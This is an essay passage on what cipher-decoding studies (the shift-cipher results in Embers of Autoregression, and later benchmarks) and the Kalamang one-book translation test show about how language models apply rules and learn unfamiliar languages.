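Othello-GPT was trained only on moves, but general-purpose language models have trained on English, many other languages and a good deal of writing about codes. Researchers can therefore give them both of the tasks that separated the telegraph learner from the student of Japanese. One is to apply a code to a language the model already handles, and the other is to learn a language it has not been trained on. In 2023 the best models did surprisingly badly at the first task, although it is the easier one.

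### Counting back thirteen letters

A shift cipher, the kind Shannon used for his table of candidates, moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet and starts again at A after Z. With a shift of thirteen, TRAIN IS ON TIME becomes GENVA VF BA GVZR. Anyone who knows the number can recover the message by counting thirteen letters from G to T, thirteen from E to R, and so on. People use this shift on internet forums to write hints that nobody will read by accident. With a shift of two, the message becomes VTCKP KU QP VKOG, and the procedure is the same but takes less counting.

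In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues encoded a hundred sentences from an online news service with each of the 25 possible alphabet shifts, then asked GPT-4, one of the strongest models at the time, to decode them. Each prompt stated the shift and included a sample sentence in both encoded and plain form.

| Shift | Sentences GPT-4 decoded correctly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 82% |
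| 2 | 2% |
| 3 | 76% |
| 13 | 51% |
| Any other | under 3% |

A person who can count back three letters can count back two, so GPT-4 can't have been applying a general procedure when it handled a shift of three well but not a shift of two. It did well on the shifts that people write about. A shift of one is the obvious textbook example, Julius Caesar used three, and online forums use thirteen. In a large sample of web text, a shift of thirteen is about sixty times as common as a shift of two. Models process text in chunks that often contain several letters, but spelling was not the problem. When McCoy and colleagues had GPT-4 spell a thousand words that each formed a single chunk, it got 99.9% right.

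The sentence mattered as well as the shift. McCoy and colleagues replaced some of the words in their news sentences with unlikely ones, and then shuffled the result:

- "Are they now building a bridge of their own?"
- "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"
- "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

When each letter was shifted thirteen places in the alphabet, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones. A person who knew no English but had a written alphabet to count along would do equally well on both.

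GPT-4's mistakes were also mostly good English. McCoy and colleagues changed single words in some sentences, so that one ended "a bridge of their owl", and GPT-4 decoded "owl" as "own". In a sentence about the need to collaborate with otters, it wrote "others". At the rarer shifts, its answers had little to do with the ciphertext. It decoded a sentence about a doctor of humanities who founded a newspaper as the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy.

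McCoy and colleagues explain this with the product that the IBM translation program used:

P(sentence | ciphertext) ∝ P(ciphertext | sentence) × P(sentence)

For somebody who has mastered the cipher, the first factor on the right is 1 for the correct sentence and 0 for every other, so how common the sentence is makes no difference. But suppose a model has learned the cipher imperfectly, and gives the ciphertext a probability of 0.6 if the last word is "owl" and 0.3 if it is "own". If "own" is also a thousand times likelier than "owl" to end that sentence, then "own" comes out 500 times likelier overall, although "owl" fits the ciphertext better. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a system trained to predict text should behave as if it multiplied these two numbers, not that the network actually does so.

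GPT-4 ran on computers that followed their rules exactly, even when its answers looked like guesses. If Searle's memoriser carried out all of GPT-4's multiplications correctly, he would still write "own" for "owl". His rules would be for combining numbers and would not include "go back thirteen letters". Training had produced an approximation to that rule that worked fairly well for a shift of thirteen letters but very badly for a shift of two. A program can therefore consist entirely of symbol manipulation and still be bad at a symbol-manipulation procedure that a child could carry out.

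This put GPT-4 in nearly the opposite position from the US Navy's kana operators, who knew the whole code but no Japanese. GPT-4 knew a great deal of English, in whatever sense a program knows a language, but only parts of the code.

### Writing out the steps

McCoy and colleagues used the simplest possible prompts and claimed only that some cases are harder for models than others, not that models can't do them. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, tested GPT-4 on single words. With an ordinary prompt it got none right at most shifts, but when the prompt led it to write out its steps first, it averaged 32%. Writing out the steps probably helped because it breaks an unfamiliar task into familiar pieces, since many web pages contain the alphabet but few contain sentences encoded with a shift of two.

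Writing out the steps did not remove the preference for real words. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) includes an example in which GPT-4o, a later model, tries to decode *udnler coptzh*, two nonsense words encrypted with a shift of three. The correct answer is *rakibo zlmqwe*. GPT-4o explained the method correctly but answered "ranker zlmqwe", getting the second word right and replacing the first with an English word.

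In September 2024 OpenAI released a version of o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts) to produce long hidden working before it answers. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated several of their tests on it in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. On shift ciphers, o1 decoded 92% of the most likely sentences and 47% of the least likely. It decoded ordinary sentences as well with a shift of twelve as with the more common shift of thirteen, but it did worse with twelve when the sentences were odd. It also produced more hidden working for odd sentences and for the shift of twelve.

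Similarly, Bryan and Harter's learner telegrapher, who could guess ahead in English, copied connected sentences faster than unconnected letters. But a telegrapher taking down random letters can check the code table and, given enough time, get nearly all of them right, whereas o1 took longer on unlikely sentences and still got half of them wrong.

Harder ciphers gave the early reasoning models more trouble. On *CipherBank* (2025), a set of decryption problems, the best of the models tested, which included o1, scored about 45 out of 100. The models often got names wrong, which is consistent with their relying on context to predict words, since the rest of a sentence gives few clues to a name.

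By the summer of 2026 several models could solve simple ciphers almost perfectly. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia et al., 2026) repeatedly tested models on ten short decoding tasks over the last two weeks of August, without letting them use other software. One task numbers the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25 and gives the rule f(x) = 25 − x, which turns HOZBVW into SLAYED. Others use rules of the form f(x) = (ax + b) mod 26, or a shift that changes with the letter's position. Some of the hidden words are deliberately misspelled, so a model that guesses the real word gets it wrong. GPT-5.5 scored 100%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 99% and GPT-5.6 Sol 95%.

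Claude Fable 5 scored 15%, but that may have little to do with its skill at ciphers. The test accepted only the bare word, and Anthropic's models often added their reasoning despite the instructions, which counted as a failure even when the word was right. Claude Opus 5, also from Anthropic, scored 85%.

These scores answer one objection to the models of 2023 by showing that a network trained to predict text can come to apply a stated rule accurately, even where plausible text would be the wrong answer. They don't show that the preference for likely answers has gone, because the test didn't compare likely words with unlikely ones. Small models clearly still have that preference. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, gave small versions of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama random strings of letters and measured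 the probability the models assigned to each of the 26 shifts that could have produced a string. Random letters have no redundancy, in Shannon's terms, so a string of any length fits every shift equally well. Yet each model favoured particular shifts, and these differed from model to model.

### One book about Kalamang

Fewer than 200 people speak Kalamang, a language of eastern Indonesia. According to Ruder's *true zero shot mt*, it is essentially absent from the text used to train language models, and it has no close relative with many speakers. The linguist Eline Visser published a grammar of it in 2022. A year later Garrett Tanzer and colleagues turned the book into a test called Machine Translation from One Book. The model receives the grammar, a word list and a few hundred Kalamang sentences with English translations, and must then translate new sentences from each language into the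 other.

This comes closer than any cipher to learning a language. Part of one of the book's sentences shows what the model has to work with:

| Kalamang | *bal* | *se* | *sorat* | *na* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word for word | dog | already | fish (object) | eat |

The four words mean that the dog ate the fish. A reader who knows that the object comes before the verb and takes the ending *-at* can build other sentences of the same kind. A reader who has only this example and its translation might work out both rules.

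In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) separated the grammar book's explanations from its example sentences and word pairs, which make up less than a fifth of it. They gave each part to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to test which one the model learned from. The scores below range from 0 to 100 and measure how many short sequences of letters and words a translation shares with a correct one.

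| What Gemini received | Length in words | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,000 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Word list only | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Examples only | 18,000 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 100,000 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Whole book, word list and 400 more sentence pairs | 113,000 | 43.7 | 46.1 |
| Examples, word list and 400 more sentence pairs | 29,000 | 40.7 | 46.6 |

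The grammar book's 80,000 words of explanation improved Gemini's translations less than a word list a ninth as long. When added to the book's example sentences, the explanations made no difference to translation into English and raised scores for translation into Kalamang by about three points. Aycock and colleagues attribute that gain to vocabulary, because the explanations include some Kalamang words missing from the examples, and scores rose with the share of the test's words that appeared in the prompt. The best score from the book alone, 38.9 for translation into Kalamang, came from a prompt of about 800 words that contained only example sentences, chosen because they shared words with the sentence to translate.

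They found much the same with Nepali and Guarani, which have more speakers and more text online. They also trained a small translation program on the book's example sentences for about an hour on one processor. It came within 0.2 points of Gemini, which was given the whole book, when translating into Kalamang. A round of back-translation made the program better at translating into English but worse at translating into Kalamang, probably because the Kalamang it produced was too poor to learn from.

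Gemini may still have learned some grammar, because examples contain grammar too. *Bal se sorat na* puts the word for "fish" before the word for "eat" whether or not anyone points out the order. To test for grammar more directly, Aycock and colleagues had Gemini pick the genuine Kalamang sentence over a copy with two neighbouring words swapped. Whatever material it received, it scored only about seven points higher than with none. On the same test in English it made no mistakes. With easier pairs it did best when it had the examples and a standardised description of both languages' features, such as word order, taken from a database. So Gemini benefited somewhat from grammatical information sorted into fixed categories, but hardly at all from the book's own explanations, which Visser wrote for linguists.

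The test is rough. Its sentences are short and easy, there were at first only fifty to translate in each direction, and no one in Aycock's group speaks Kalamang. Tanzer and colleagues also had a person study the same materials, but Aycock and colleagues doubt that comparison because the person may have kept learning from the test sentences while translating them. Gemini 1.5 Flash was the cheaper of Google's two models at the time and is now more than two years old.

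### Rules without examples

In a real grammar book the rules and examples are hard to separate completely. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) avoids the difficulty with artificial languages. A *synchronous grammar* describes two languages at once, by giving each rule two right-hand sides:

sentence → subject verb object | subject object verb

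Other rules pair the words of the two languages. If the grammar pairs *dog* with *bal*, *eats* with *na* and *fish* with *sor*, then "dog eats fish" becomes *bal sor na*, with the verb last. Anyone can use the rules to translate any sentence of one language into the other. The researchers gave models such a grammar and had them translate.

The models could translate using a grammar they were given, but only on a small scale. This still contradicts the stronger reading of Aycock's result. The models handled sentences of under ten words well and did noticeably worse beyond twenty. Some managed grammars of a few hundred words, but their scores fell sharply as the grammars approached the several thousand words that a human language needs. They had no trouble with a different word order but struggled with endings that have to agree with the subject, especially when the source language had no such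 endings.

A person would also find large grammars tiring, but a simple program that applied the rules would translate just as reliably however large the grammar or long the sentence. On this task, the models of early 2026 again fell somewhere between a program that follows rules and a reader who has grasped the general idea.

Researchers have also begun to train models to translate unfamiliar languages from reference material. *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026) uses dictionary entries, sample sentences and passages from grammars of endangered languages such as Gyeli and Ulwa, and has the model reason about the grammar step by step before translating. This is closer to how a linguistics student works through an unfamiliar language than to how people learn to speak one.

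### What the model brings to the book

A synchronous grammar is the kind of translation manual Lewis objected to. Like the reader of the Turkish–Finnish table, someone who knew neither language could apply it perfectly without knowing what any sentence was about. A perfect score on the artificial languages would therefore be evidence only of skill with symbols.

The Kalamang test differs in that one of the two languages is English, which the model has practiced most. The word list pairs *bal* with *dog*, much as the Morse table pairs one long signal with T. If *dog* already means something to the model, *bal* now means the same. If it doesn't, the book has only connected *bal* to another string, though one that the model has already connected to a great many others. The translations would be equally good either way, so the test can't show whether Bender and Koller or their critics are right.

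The explanations also depend on earlier knowledge. A reader has to know what an object is to use the statement that *-at* marks the object, and a model has had thousands of grammar lessons about other languages to learn that from. Even the small translation program had trained on many languages before it received its first Kalamang sentence.

The models resemble Michael Ventris more than a child learning a first language, because he too was building on what he already knew when he deciphered Linear B. He knew Greek, the names of Cretan towns, and the kinds of things palace clerks list. He had far less help than a model has with Kalamang, since nobody had written him a grammar or translated a single tablet. Linear A remains undeciphered, in part because its language has no known relative.

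A person who had learned Kalamang from the book could also go to the village, ask for fish, and tell from the speakers' faces whether she had got the ending right. She would have known what fish are before she opened the book. A Kalamang child learns the word *sor* ("fish") without a book or a word list, and has no earlier language to translate it into, unless Fodor is right that children already think in an innate language, Mentalese.
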